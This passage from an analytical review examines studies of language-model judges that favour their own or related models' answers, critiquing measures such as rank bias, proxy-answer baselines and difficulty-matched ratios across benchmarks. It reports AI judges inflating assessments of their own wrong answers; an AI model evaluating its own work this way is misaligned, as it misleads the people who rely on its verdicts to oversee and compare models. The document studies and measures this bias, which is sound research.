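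Roytburg and colleagues object that the regression doesn't separate harmful from legitimate self-preference. A positive bonus could mean that the judge overrates its bad answers, its good answers or both. Spiliopoulou and colleagues themselves list prompt difficulty among the factors that may still affect their estimates.

### Every judge ranks every model

If several models answer the same questions and each model judges all the answers, every answer is judged by the model that wrote it and by the others. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used this design with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 questions that practising doctors submitted to a clinical search service. Each model then saw all eight answers to a question, without names and in random order, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria,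 and ranked them from best to worst.

The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank the seven outside judges give an answer minus the rank its own author gives it. If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, the bias is +2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out. A judge's strictness cancels out too, because every judge assigns the same eight ranks however low its scores are.

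On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than outsiders did, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. All eight judges had a positive bias. The other two measures in the study were the difference in scores for the same answer and the share of competitors that a judge ranked below its own answer. They often disagree with the main one:

| Judge | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (points out of 5) | Competitors ranked below its own answer |
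|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than outsiders did, yet ranked them above nearly all the others. This is probably because it marks every answer strictly. Qwen 3.5 122B showed the opposite pattern. It scored its own answers generously, but they were too weak to win many comparisons, so its win rate alone would not have revealed the bias.

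The rank measure is also limited, because it can't show a large bias for a judge whose answers already rank near the top. Claude Opus 5 beat 99.4% of competitors in its own rankings, an average rank of about 1.04, while the outside judges placed its answers at about 2.0. No answer can rank above first, so its bias of +0.97 was almost the largest it could have shown. Its place in the middle of the eight judges is therefore weak evidence of how much it favours itself.

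When Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria for 100 of the questions, the average bias was +1.26. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly. In 200 simulated consultations with a patient, the bias was between +0.53 and +0.62, depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw. Each model answered each question only once, and the study has no ratings from doctors. Without those ratings, we can't rule out that a judge is right when it ranks its own answer first and outsiders rank it fifth.

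### Judges from the same family

*Who Judges Matters* uses a similar design to study favouritism between related models. Its judges came from four families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and none judged its own text. They compared answers to 194 prompts in every pairing of families and in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. In each comparison, an answer receives one unit of support if the judge picks it in both orders, and the two answers receive half each if the judge picks different winners.

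A natural way to look for favouritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The study shows why this fails. A judge from a strong family will favour that family simply because its answers are better, and the resulting figures had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall strength. The solution is to compare different judges' support for the same family:

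| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for other families | Difference | Other judges' average support for this family | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16.0 | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | +5.7 | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | +5.6 | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | +7.6 |

Qwen's and Yi's judges each give their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges do, and the average for the four families is 6.7 points. The flawed comparison made Qwen's judge look very biased because Qwen is strong, and it made Yi's look fair because Yi is weak. (The last column comes from unrounded figures, so Llama's entry differs slightly from the subtraction.)

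Position bias probably makes this an underestimate. Swapping the order reversed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and counting each reversal as a tie removes any favouritism in those comparisons from the average. The average rises to 21.1 points when only the stable verdicts are counted, but those verdicts are a selected group in which some judges appear much more often than others, so the study doesn't present the higher figure as a better estimate.

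Human judgements of quality did not explain the effect. Two annotators agreed on the verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and when the experimenters added these verdicts to their statistical model, the estimated family effect hardly changed. Answers from a judge's own family were also more familiar to it, in that it assigned each token about twice as much probability, on average, as it did in answers from other families. Allowing for this familiarity reduced the family effect by 61%. The experimenters warn that familiarity may not cause that share of the effect, because something else may make a judge both better at predicting an answer and more likely to favour it.

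Shared misconceptions are one possible explanation, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more mistakes. A Qwen judge may accept a false claim in another Qwen model's answer, and the claim may also be predictable to that judge. Human verdicts identify the better answer, but they can't show whether this judge could recognise it.

### What outside judges cannot correct

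Outside judges remove the effects of an answer's quality, which influences every judge who reads it, and of a judge's strictness, which influences every answer it marks. A judge's mistake about one problem remains after the subtraction because it isn't common to all judges or all answers. If the judge had the same misconception when it wrote its own answer, the mistake makes it favour that answer.

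Suppose good judges give 8 points to a correct answer and 2 to a wrong one. Model A answers 100 problems and gets 20 wrong, each because of a misconception. When it judges answers to those 20 problems, it gives 8 to any answer that fits its misconception and 2 to the correct one, whoever wrote them. On the other 80, it judges perfectly. Model C also gets 20 problems wrong. On 8 of these, it shares A's misconception and gives the same wrong answer. A answers the other 12 correctly.

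| | Average score from good outside judges | Average score from A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answers | 6.80 | 8.00 | +1.20 |
| C's answers | 6.80 | 6.56 | −0.24 |

A appears to overrate itself by 1.2 points and to underrate C slightly, although authorship does not affect its scores. C loses more points on the 12 correct answers that A marks down for contradicting its misconceptions than it gains on the 8 wrong answers that A accepts. Correcting for strictness increases A's apparent favouritism to 1.44 points, because A scores C's answers lower than the outsiders do.

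Adding outside judges would only make the 6.80 more precise. The regression of Spiliopoulou and colleagues would have the same flaw, even with perfect human scores. Among the answers that people rated 2, A gives its own an average of 8 and C's an average of 4.4. The regression uses one strictness and one sensitivity per judge for all problems, so it would attribute the difference between these averages to a bonus for A's own answers.

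Comparing the two models' mistakes on the same problems would avoid this. On the 8 problems where both gave the same wrong answer, A gives both answers 8 points, so it shows no self-preference on these problems.

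## Swapping in another model's wrong answer

An experimenter can keep the problem the same and change only whose wrong answer the judge sees. The judge compares its own wrong answer with the reference answer, then compares another model's wrong answer with the same reference. If the problem is too hard for the judge, its support for the wrong answer should stay about the same after the swap. If the judge favours its own work, that support should fall.

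Roytburg and colleagues turned this swap into a procedure, which they call the evaluator quality baseline:

1. Keep the problems on which the judge's own answer loses to the reference answer, according to the ground truth.
2. For each of these problems, find proxy answers, which are answers by other models that also lose to that reference answer.
3. Have the judge compare its own answer with the reference answer in both orders, and average the two vote probabilities.
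4. Do the same for each proxy answer. If a problem has several proxies, average over them.
5. On each problem, subtract the support for the proxies from the support for the judge's own answer.
6. Average these differences and test whether the average is above zero.

For problem x, the difference is

Δ(x) = s(x, own, reference) − s(x, proxy, reference),

where s is the judge's probability of voting for the first answer over the second. The average of Δ is the remainder, the part of the harmful rate that is left after the subtraction. In the earlier invented example, where a judge voted for its own wrong answers 51% of the time and would have voted for anyone else's 43% of the time, the remainder is the 8 points that came from favouritism.

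The method matches answers rather than models, so any model that failed a problem can supply a proxy for that problem, including a strong model that solves most others.

Three invented problems show how the test works:

| | Own wrong answer | Proxy answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Problem 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| Problem 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.517 | +0.033 |

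This judge has a harmful rate of 55%, which looks like a preference for itself, but the remainder is only 3.3 points. To see whether 3.3 points could be chance, we compare it with how much the differences vary. Their standard deviation is 0.076, so the standard error of the average is 0.076 / √3 = 0.044, and

t = 0.033 / 0.044 ≈ 0.76.

With three problems, t would have to exceed 2.92 to be significant at the 5% level, so the 55% gives no evidence of self-preference. It doesn't rule out self-preference either, since the same average and spread over about 17 problems would be significant.

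The test is paired, so it uses the differences on each problem. Wrong answers to problem 1 get more votes than wrong answers to problem 3, whoever wrote them, and pairing removes that variation. If we compared the two columns as unrelated samples, t would drop to 0.34. The test is also one-sided. It can detect only remainders above zero, so it doesn't distinguish a judge that marks its own answers down from one that treats all models' answers alike.

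### Four studies repeated

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 evaluation pairs by their count. They took the maths, MMLU and programming problems from Chen and colleagues, with the same eleven judges and seven reference models. *Beyond the Surface* supplied AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and the translations. The news summaries follow Panickssery and colleagues and come from the CNN/DailyMail and XSum collections. The last test, QuALITY, consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Mahbub and Feng used it in 2025 to study whether rewording an answer hides its author.

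Most of the judges are models released between 2023 and early 2025, such as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models. Ansari and colleagues tested much newer judges, which did rank their own answers higher than outsiders did, but their design had no matched wrong answers to subtract as a baseline.

The main results cover 54 combinations of judge and test. Averaged over the judges in each test, with equal weight for each, they come to:

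| Test | Judges | Average harmful rate | Average remainder (points) | Judges with a significant positive remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 11 | 39.4% | +2.0 | 2 |
| MMLU | 11 | 49.1% | +6.9 | 7 |
| MBPP+ | 11 | 32.7% | +4.4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval | 8 | 38.4% | +6.6 | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | 3 | 35.0% | +11.0 | 3 |
| Translation | 3 | 32.2% | +4.8 | 3 |
| QuALITY | 3 | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 2 | 48.0% | −20.0 | 0 |
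| XSum | 2 | 48.6% | −21.3 | 0 |

In every test, most of the harmful rate disappears, but 28 of the 54 remainders are positive and significant. Chance would produce about three such remainders if no judge favoured itself and the proxies were a perfect match. Something other than chance therefore separates these judges' own wrong answers from the proxies, though it need not be authorship.

The number of significant results is a poor measure of how much self-preference there is, because it also depends on sample size. A remainder of 1.0 point over 107 problems is significant for Llama-3.1-8B on MBPP+, while a remainder of 9.4 points over 29 problems narrowly misses significance for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.

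The AlpacaEval sample sizes also seem inflated. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 1,476 losing answers there, all against a single reference model, but *Beyond the Surface* used only 500 prompts. The same prompts must therefore appear several times, perhaps once for each proxy. A t-test treats every entry as independent, so the repeats make the results look more certain than they are.

Roytburg and colleagues did not expect models to show so much more self-preference on MMLU than on MATH500, because MMLU questions have definite answers. They suggest that training as an assistant gives each model a persuasive style that affects its own verdicts. Another possibility is that errors on factual questions come from confident false beliefs more often than errors in maths, which are more often slips. A judge with a false belief supports the answer that fits it, and a proxy answer from another model may not.

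### Similar rates, different judges

The harmful rate and the remainder can rank judges very differently. In this selection, the third column is the harmful rate minus the remainder:

| Judge and test | Support for own wrong answers | Support for proxies | Remainder | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
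| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 | 873 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Of the eight judges on AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B has the highest harmful rate and Qwen2.5-32B the lowest. After the subtraction, the small model shows no self-preference and the larger one has the second-highest remainder. Qwen2.5-32B seldom votes for a worse answer, but when it does, the answer is disproportionately its own. A developer who went by the harmful rate would try to correct the wrong model. (In their discussion of these rankings, Roytburg and colleagues say that Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49% to 3.2%, but their table gives 39.1% and 6.8 points.)

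A remainder near zero may mean that Qwen2.5-0.5B is guessing or voting for whichever answer comes first. In either case, any self-preference could have little effect on its votes.

The 54.1% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 is an average probability, while the 86% that Chen and colleagues published counts votes, so a judge's slight lean towards its own answer in both orders scores as a full vote. Their equal weighting of opponents adds to the gap, as the results against each opponent show:

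| Opponent | Votes for own wrong answer (Chen) | Probability for own wrong answer (Roytburg) | Probability for proxies (Roytburg) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40.6% | 17.6% | +23.0 |
| Mistral-Small | 50% | 21.2% | 4.4% | +16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 61.5% | 44.6% | +16.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 71.9% | 58.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 96.5% | 57.7% | +38.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 99.6% | 94.7% | +4.9 |

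Across these six opponents, the votes average 84% and the probabilities 65%. The remaining drop from 65% to 54% comes from weighting. GPT-4o probably has more weight in the overall figure because it solves the most problems that Qwen2.5-72B fails, and the judge's support for itself was comparatively low against GPT-4o.

All six remainders are positive, which makes the overall +20.0 more credible. They are not independent, though, because the whole sample is 20 problems and several opponents will have solved the same ones. The remainder for Mistral-7B could not have exceeded 5.3 points however much the judge favoured itself, because the judge gave the proxies 94.7%.

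The same breakdown is less reassuring for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU. Its remainder ranges from −2.2 to +24.5 points across the seven opponents, with an unweighted average of 12.4. The overall figure of +23.3 is higher than the remainder for six of the seven opponents, so it must depend heavily on how the calculation weights the problems. The difference is probably real, but it may be closer to 12 points than to 23.

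Larger judges tend to have larger remainders. On MMLU, the remainders for the five Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters are 2.8, 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points. For the four Llama models, they rise from −12.6 for the smallest to +23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. Chen and colleagues had found that harmful rates rise with ability, which could have been just because the problems strong models fail are harder. But the comparison with the proxies uses the same problems, so difficulty alone can't explain why the trend remains after the subtraction.

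### What the 89.6% measures

Roytburg and colleagues summarise their results by attributing 89.6% of measured self-preference to evaluator quality. For each judge and test, they calculate how far the harmful rate falls as a share of its original value:

relative reduction = (harmful rate − remainder) / harmful rate.

For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, this is (54.1 − 20.0) / 54.1 = 63%.

The relative reduction is the judge's support for other models' wrong answers (the proxies) divided by its support for its own, so it can be high even when favouritism is strong. For example, a judge might guess between a correct answer and any other model's wrong one, but always vote for its own wrong answer. That would be extreme favouritism, yet the relative reduction would be 50%, as if half the judge's self-preference had been measurement error. The 89.6% makes sense as a correction to studies that treated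 the entire harmful rate as self-preference, but it doesn't mean that favouritism is only a tenth as serious as those studies suggested.

Negative remainders also distort the average, because they produce reductions of more than 100%, such as the 167% for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU. Suppose two judges have harmful rates of 50%, with remainders of +25 and −25 points. Their relative reductions are 50% and 150%, which average to 100%. A reader would conclude from that average that no self-preference remains, although the first judge still gives its own wrong answers 25 points of extra support.

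The published figure appears to leave out the four GPT results on news summaries. The other 50 average about 89.5%, and all 54 average 93.5%. Capping each of the 50 at 100% lowers their average to 85.4%. These adjustments don't change the overall finding, but percentage points are easier to interpret than percentages of percentages. Across the 50 results, the average harmful rate is 38.8% and the average remainder is 4.8 percentage points. Among the 28 significant results, the remainder averages about 10 percentage points.

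In the table, 89.6% is an average reduction in size, and 51% is the share of results that remain significant. The conference website also describes the 89.6% in other ways. In the lay summary there, Roytburg and colleagues write that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances, which can't be right if about half of the results are still significant. The abstract on the same page connects the 89.6% to the share of results that remain significant. A reader could conclude that those results contain most of the self-preference, which the table doesn't show.

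### How sure the judge is

A judge that guesses should be unsure of its votes. Roytburg and colleagues measured this with entropy, which for a vote probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when the judge gives each answer a probability of 0.5, about 0.47 when it gives one of them 0.9, and close to 0 when it is almost certain.

For each judge and test, Roytburg and colleagues averaged the entropy of the judge's votes on problems it had failed, once with its own wrong answer in the comparison and once with a proxy's. The two averages had a correlation of 0.85, so judges that were unsure about their own wrong answers also tended to be unsure about other models' wrong answers. This fits the idea that the uncertainty comes from the problem and the judge, regardless of who wrote the answer. They conclude that narcissism is unlikely to be the source of the uncertainty.

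But entropy is the same for p = 0.9 as for p = 0.1, so a judge that gave its own wrong answers 0.9 and everyone else's 0.1 would have identical entropy in both conditions. The comparison would miss this blatant favouritism, so even a perfect correlation would leave the remainders unexplained.

High entropy may not mean the judge is in doubt, either. If the calculation averages over both answer orders before computing entropy, as the formula suggests, a judge that confidently picks whichever answer comes first will look completely unsure.

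They also compared problems the judge had failed with problems where its own answer was better. Entropy was higher on the failed problems in 41 of 56 experiments, as the difficulty explanation predicts. The average gap was only 0.106, about the same as a drop in vote probability from 0.80 to 0.74. Judges are somewhat less sure on the problems they fail, but their votes are still far from random.

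### How well the proxies match

The subtraction isolates the effect of authorship only if the proxy answers are as tempting as the judge's own answer to a reader who doesn't care who wrote them. Step 2 ensures only that both answers lose to the reference answer, and one may lose by much more than the other.

Roytburg and colleagues checked the match by comparing how often each judge's answers beat the reference answers with how often its proxies' answers did. The two win rates were similar, with a correlation of about 0.85. The researchers reason that a much stronger model would supply few proxies because it would share few of the judge's failures.

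That argument works for weak judges, but the models that share a strong judge's failures are mostly weaker than it, because they fail nearly everything it fails. A win rate also describes a model's answers over a whole test, while the remainder depends only on its failures, and two models with the same win rate can make very different mistakes.

If a judge also favours models from its own family, proxies from that family will attract extra support, and subtracting that support will hide some of the judge's self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without these proxies and report little change. Using more proxies per problem didn't shift the average either, though adding proxies can't correct a mismatch that they all share.

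The negative remainders suggest that such mismatches exist. Of the 54 results, 21 are at or below zero, and in 13 the judge supported other models' wrong answers so much more than its own that a test in the opposite direction would have been significant.

One explanation is that these judges are biased against their own answers, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B. Llama-3.2-3B may be another case. Chen and colleagues found that it voted for its own answer in only 5% of its MMLU comparisons, including those where its answer was right. Its low harmful rate on MMLU is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. But a small model may also write answers that look bad to any reader, and a judge could reject them for that reason, whoever wrote them.

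The choice of proxies probably explains part of the GPT-4 result. They came from Llama-3.1-405B, Hermes-3-405B and DeepSeek-V3, all released more than a year after GPT-4 first appeared. These models' losing summaries may be better than GPT-4's, in which case GPT-4 would be right to prefer them.

The ground truth could add to this. GPT-5.2, which comes from the same company as GPT-4, decided which of two summaries was better. If GPT-5.2 slightly favours text by related models, a GPT-4 summary has to be clearly poor before it loses, while a DeepSeek summary can lose a close contest. GPT-4's own losing summaries would then be worse than the proxies, and the remainder would be negative even for an impartial judge, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 is free of self-preference.

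If a mismatch can lower a remainder by 18 points, it can presumably raise one by a similar amount. A strong judge's wrong answers may be more convincing than those of the weaker models used as its proxies. Even an impartial judge would then support the strong judge's answers more, and the extra support would look like self-preference. This would also make remainders grow with the judge's size, as they do on MMLU.

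### The same wrong answer

A proxy can also make an error that the judge's misconception doesn't support. The judge that arrived at 21 might give its own answer a probability of 0.95 against the correct 19, but give a proxy's answer of 20 only 0.40. That 55-point difference has nothing to do with authorship. Even if half the proxies also answered 21, the average difference would be about 28 points.

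Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the maths, MMLU and programming tests using only proxies with the same wrong final answer as the judge. In a separate check, they used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, which addresses the worry about strong judges and weak proxies. Six of the eleven judges show the range of results, in points, with standard errors in brackets:

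| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong final answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (2.5) | +7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +11.8 (2.4) | +3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +13.5 (2.3) | +2.1 (3.2) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.8 (1.5) | −3.1 (1.9) | −3.9 (2.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 (1.9) | −5.4 (2.8) | −3.7 (4.2) |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | +3.2 (3.8) |

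For Qwen2.5-72B, requiring the same wrong answer removes 4.9 of the 12.8 points. We would expect this drop if shared misconceptions had been mistaken for self-preference, but the standard errors are so large that it could be noise. For Llama-3.3-70B, the remainder triples, which shared misconceptions can't explain.

The rise may come from a change in the sample. A problem stays in the analysis only if some other model made the same mistake as the judge, so the filter keeps more of the problems with a common wrong answer and drops those where only the judge gave that answer. The judge may treat the two groups differently. Separating the effect of better-matched proxies from that of a different set of problems would require computing both remainders on the problems that pass the filter.

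There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact changes. The "all proxies" column differs from the main results. Averaging its three tests gives Llama-3.3-70B +9.5 points instead of +4.4, and Gemma-2-27B +3.6 instead of −6.8. It's also unclear what counts as the same final answer in programming problems, where the answer is a whole function. Roytburg and colleagues call the results directionally consistent and say that only two judges changed sign, but in the same-answer column three of the eleven did, all from small positive values to negative ones.

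Still, three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B) keep a clearly positive remainder when the proxies give the same wrong answer, each at least three standard errors above zero. The other eight judges' remainders are all negative. A belief in the wrong final answer can't fully explain the three positive remainders, because the proxies reached that answer too.

The evidence for self-preference is weaker when the proxies are about as accurate as the judges. Only Qwen2.5-72B's remainder is still more than two standard errors above zero, and Qwen2.5-32B's shrinks by two-thirds. This check uses fewer proxies and has larger errors, so it can't show that the other judges are impartial. But we would expect this result if weak proxies had been inflating the remainders of strong judges.

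Neither check controls for both problems, and two solutions with the same wrong answer can still have different working. One model may reach 21 through a tidy derivation that miscounts only at the end, while another makes an obvious error in the second line. Even a judge unaffected by who wrote a solution could find the tidy one harder to reject.

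## Matching how hard the mistakes are to spot

Two wrong answers to the same problem can differ in how easily a judge catches them. Suppose any careful judge overlooks 40% of model A's mistakes, which are subtle, and 5% of model B's, which are blatant. As a judge, A would accept its own mistakes eight times as often as B's. An impartial judge would do the same, so this gap alone doesn't show that A favors its own answers.

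Strong models' mistakes seem to be harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and then mark samples of each other's solutions as correct or incorrect. The stronger the model behind a wrong solution, the less often the judges rejected it. The difficulty of the problem mainly affected whether judges recognised correct solutions, and had no consistent effect on whether they rejected wrong ones. Difficulty still matters in a pairwise comparison, because the judge sees a correct answer as well as a wrong one. But even when two models fail the same problem, the judge may find one model's mistake much easier to catch.

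In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked solutions to advanced maths problems step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, which could suggest self-preference. But GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so they may have been subtler. All three judges caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models. Subtle errors don't explain why Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. It may favour its own work or simply follow it better.

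### One answer, one criterion

The rubric study by Pombal and colleagues includes several checks for subtle mistakes. Twelve models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT and Claude 4.5 families answered the prompts and then judged every model's answers, including their own, one criterion at a time. A program determines the ground truth for IFEval (following instructions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). For HealthBench (medical conversations), the ground truth is the majority vote of five of the judges, one from each family.

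For each judge, they calculate

ratio = share of its own failures that it wrongly passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes.

A failure here is a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated. The ratio allows for general leniency, since a judge that wrongly passes 30% of everyone's failures gets a ratio of 1, as does one that wrongly passes 5%. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed, or 38.0%. It wrongly passed an average of 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed, which gives a ratio of 20.15.

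These are the ratios for the largest judge in each family, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
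| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

Eleven of the twelve judges have a ratio above 1 on IFEval, and ten do on LiveCodeBench. On HealthBench, five have a ratio below 1, and four of those are further below 1 than chance would explain. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 17% of its own failures on HealthBench, compared with 24% of unrelated models' failures.

GPT-5's IFEval result is very uncertain because its answers failed only 32 criteria, of which it wrongly passed 7 as the judge. If it had wrongly passed 5, the ratio would have been 1.05 instead of 1.47. The interval for its LiveCodeBench result is probably too narrow, since Pombal and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual tests as if they were independent. Each problem has about 33 tests, so GPT-5's 337 failures could come from little more than a dozen faulty programs. A judge that misses the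 bug in one program may wrongly pass many tests.

On HealthBench, the panel that supplies the ground truth includes a model from every judge's family, which can hide self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues left the judge's own family out of the panel, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The other judges' ratios barely changed.

### Comparing models of similar quality

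One check for subtle mistakes divides the twelve models into three groups of four by HealthBench score. It then compares how each judge treats its own failures with how it treats failures by unrelated models in the same group.

If strong models make subtler mistakes, matching should lower the ratios of strong judges and raise those of weak ones. That is roughly what happened. All four ratios in the top group fell, including GPT-5's (from 1.54 to 1.38) and Qwen 3 235B's (from 1.12 to 0.95). In the bottom group, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and Gemma 3 4B from 1.16 to 1.35, while the two Llama models hardly changed. The original ratios had therefore overstated self-preference in some strong judges and understated it in some weak ones.

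The match is poor for GPT-5, however. It scored 0.71 on HealthBench, while the two unrelated models in its group scored 0.61 and 0.59, so GPT-5's mistakes could still be subtler than theirs.

### Criteria that both models fail

Another check compares GPT-5 with one model at a time and keeps only the criteria that both models fail. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 5.45 times as often as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.07–12.80) and 12.33 times as often as those of Qwen 3 235B (6.45–39.00). Against GPT-oss-120B, which comes from the same company, the ratio was 7.14 (3.92–23.52). These intervals are wide because each comparison has fewer than 250 tests and GPT-5 wrongly passed few of the other model's failures. On HealthBench, the ratio against GPT-oss-120B was 1.30 (1.18–1.46).

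This check is the most like Roytburg and colleagues' proxy test, because both models have failed at the same thing. It rules out the possibility that GPT-5's ratio is high only because the tests it fails are harder to judge. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. For example, one may crash on every input while the other mishandles a single rare case.

The published figures for GPT-oss-120B are also inconsistent. It is GPT-5's only relative in the study, so GPT-5's family ratio of 11.91 on LiveCodeBench implies that GPT-5 wrongly passed about 22% of GPT-oss-120B's failures. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures, which gives a ratio of 1.7. But the one-against-one table gives a ratio of 5.49 before the restriction to shared failures. HealthBench has a smaller mismatch of the same kind (1.12 and 1.26). The two tables may average over problems differently, but the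 gap on LiveCodeBench is large enough to cast some doubt on the exact figures for this pair.

### Answers that are equally hard to judge

The most direct check for subtle mistakes measures how hard each answer is to judge. For each answer, Pombal and colleagues calculated the share of correct verdicts across all twelve judges. A low share means the answer was hard to judge. They then grouped answers with similar shares and recalculated the ratio within each group.

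By this measure, strong models' failures do tend to be in answers that are hard to judge. On LiveCodeBench, 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in answers where fewer than 70% of verdicts were right, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, one of the two weakest models at programming.

These are the ratios for the four best programmers in the main groups:

| Verdicts that were right | GPT-5 | GPT-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3 235B |
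|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 20.15 | 5.97 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 50–60% | 13.74 (9.94–19.29) | 1.13 (0.59–1.84) | 1.86 (1.56–2.14) | 0.78 (0.40–1.23) |
| 60–70% | 14.66 (8.94–21.48) | 1.98 (0.83–3.24) | 1.33 (1.11–1.60) | 0.93 (0.58–1.38) |
| 70–80% | 7.36 (1.50–15.55) | 3.98 (1.48–7.33) | 2.06 (1.45–2.89) | 0.25 (0.06–0.61) |
| 80–90% | 0.00 | 7.35 (1.34–21.10) | 2.76 (0.89–5.22) | 2.28 (0.79–4.49) |

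GPT-5's ratio falls but stays far above 1 in the three harder groups. In the 80–90% group, GPT-5 didn't wrongly pass any of its own failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio is about as high within the groups as it was overall. The result for GPT-oss-120B is less clear, because its ratio falls a lot in two of the groups but not in the others.

The check has a weakness, however, because the share of correct verdicts covers all the tests for a program, including those it passed. Suppose a program has a subtle bug that makes it fail 4 of its 40 tests, and every judge believes that it passes all 40. The judges are right about 36 tests, or 90%. Another program fails all 40, and the judges notice 36 of the failures. They are again right 90% of the time, so the two programs would be in the same group. But the judges missed every failure of the first program and only a tenth of the second's. If the first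 program came from GPT-5 and the second from a weaker model, GPT-5 would have a ratio of 10 without favouring itself.

A better check would measure how often outside judges miss the specific failures that GPT-5 missed in its own work. The study comes close to this in another result, where the five judges in the first table voted as a committee. On LiveCodeBench, the committee wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.18 times as often as those of models unrelated to GPT-5 (3.64–4.69). A majority needs three votes, so each time at least two judges from other families must also have wrongly passed the work. The same ratio was 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, 0.95 for Qwen 3 235B's, 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick's and 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B's.

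GPT-5's failures are therefore harder for other judges to spot too, which probably explains a good part of its ratio of 20.15. Dividing 20.15 by 4.18 leaves a factor of about 4.8, but this is only a rough guide to what GPT-5 adds, because GPT-5 has a vote on the committee and its lower error rate on unrelated models' programs makes large ratios easier to reach.

Length may also matter. Across all twelve judges on LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own answers and 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues note that longer answers may be harder to evaluate.

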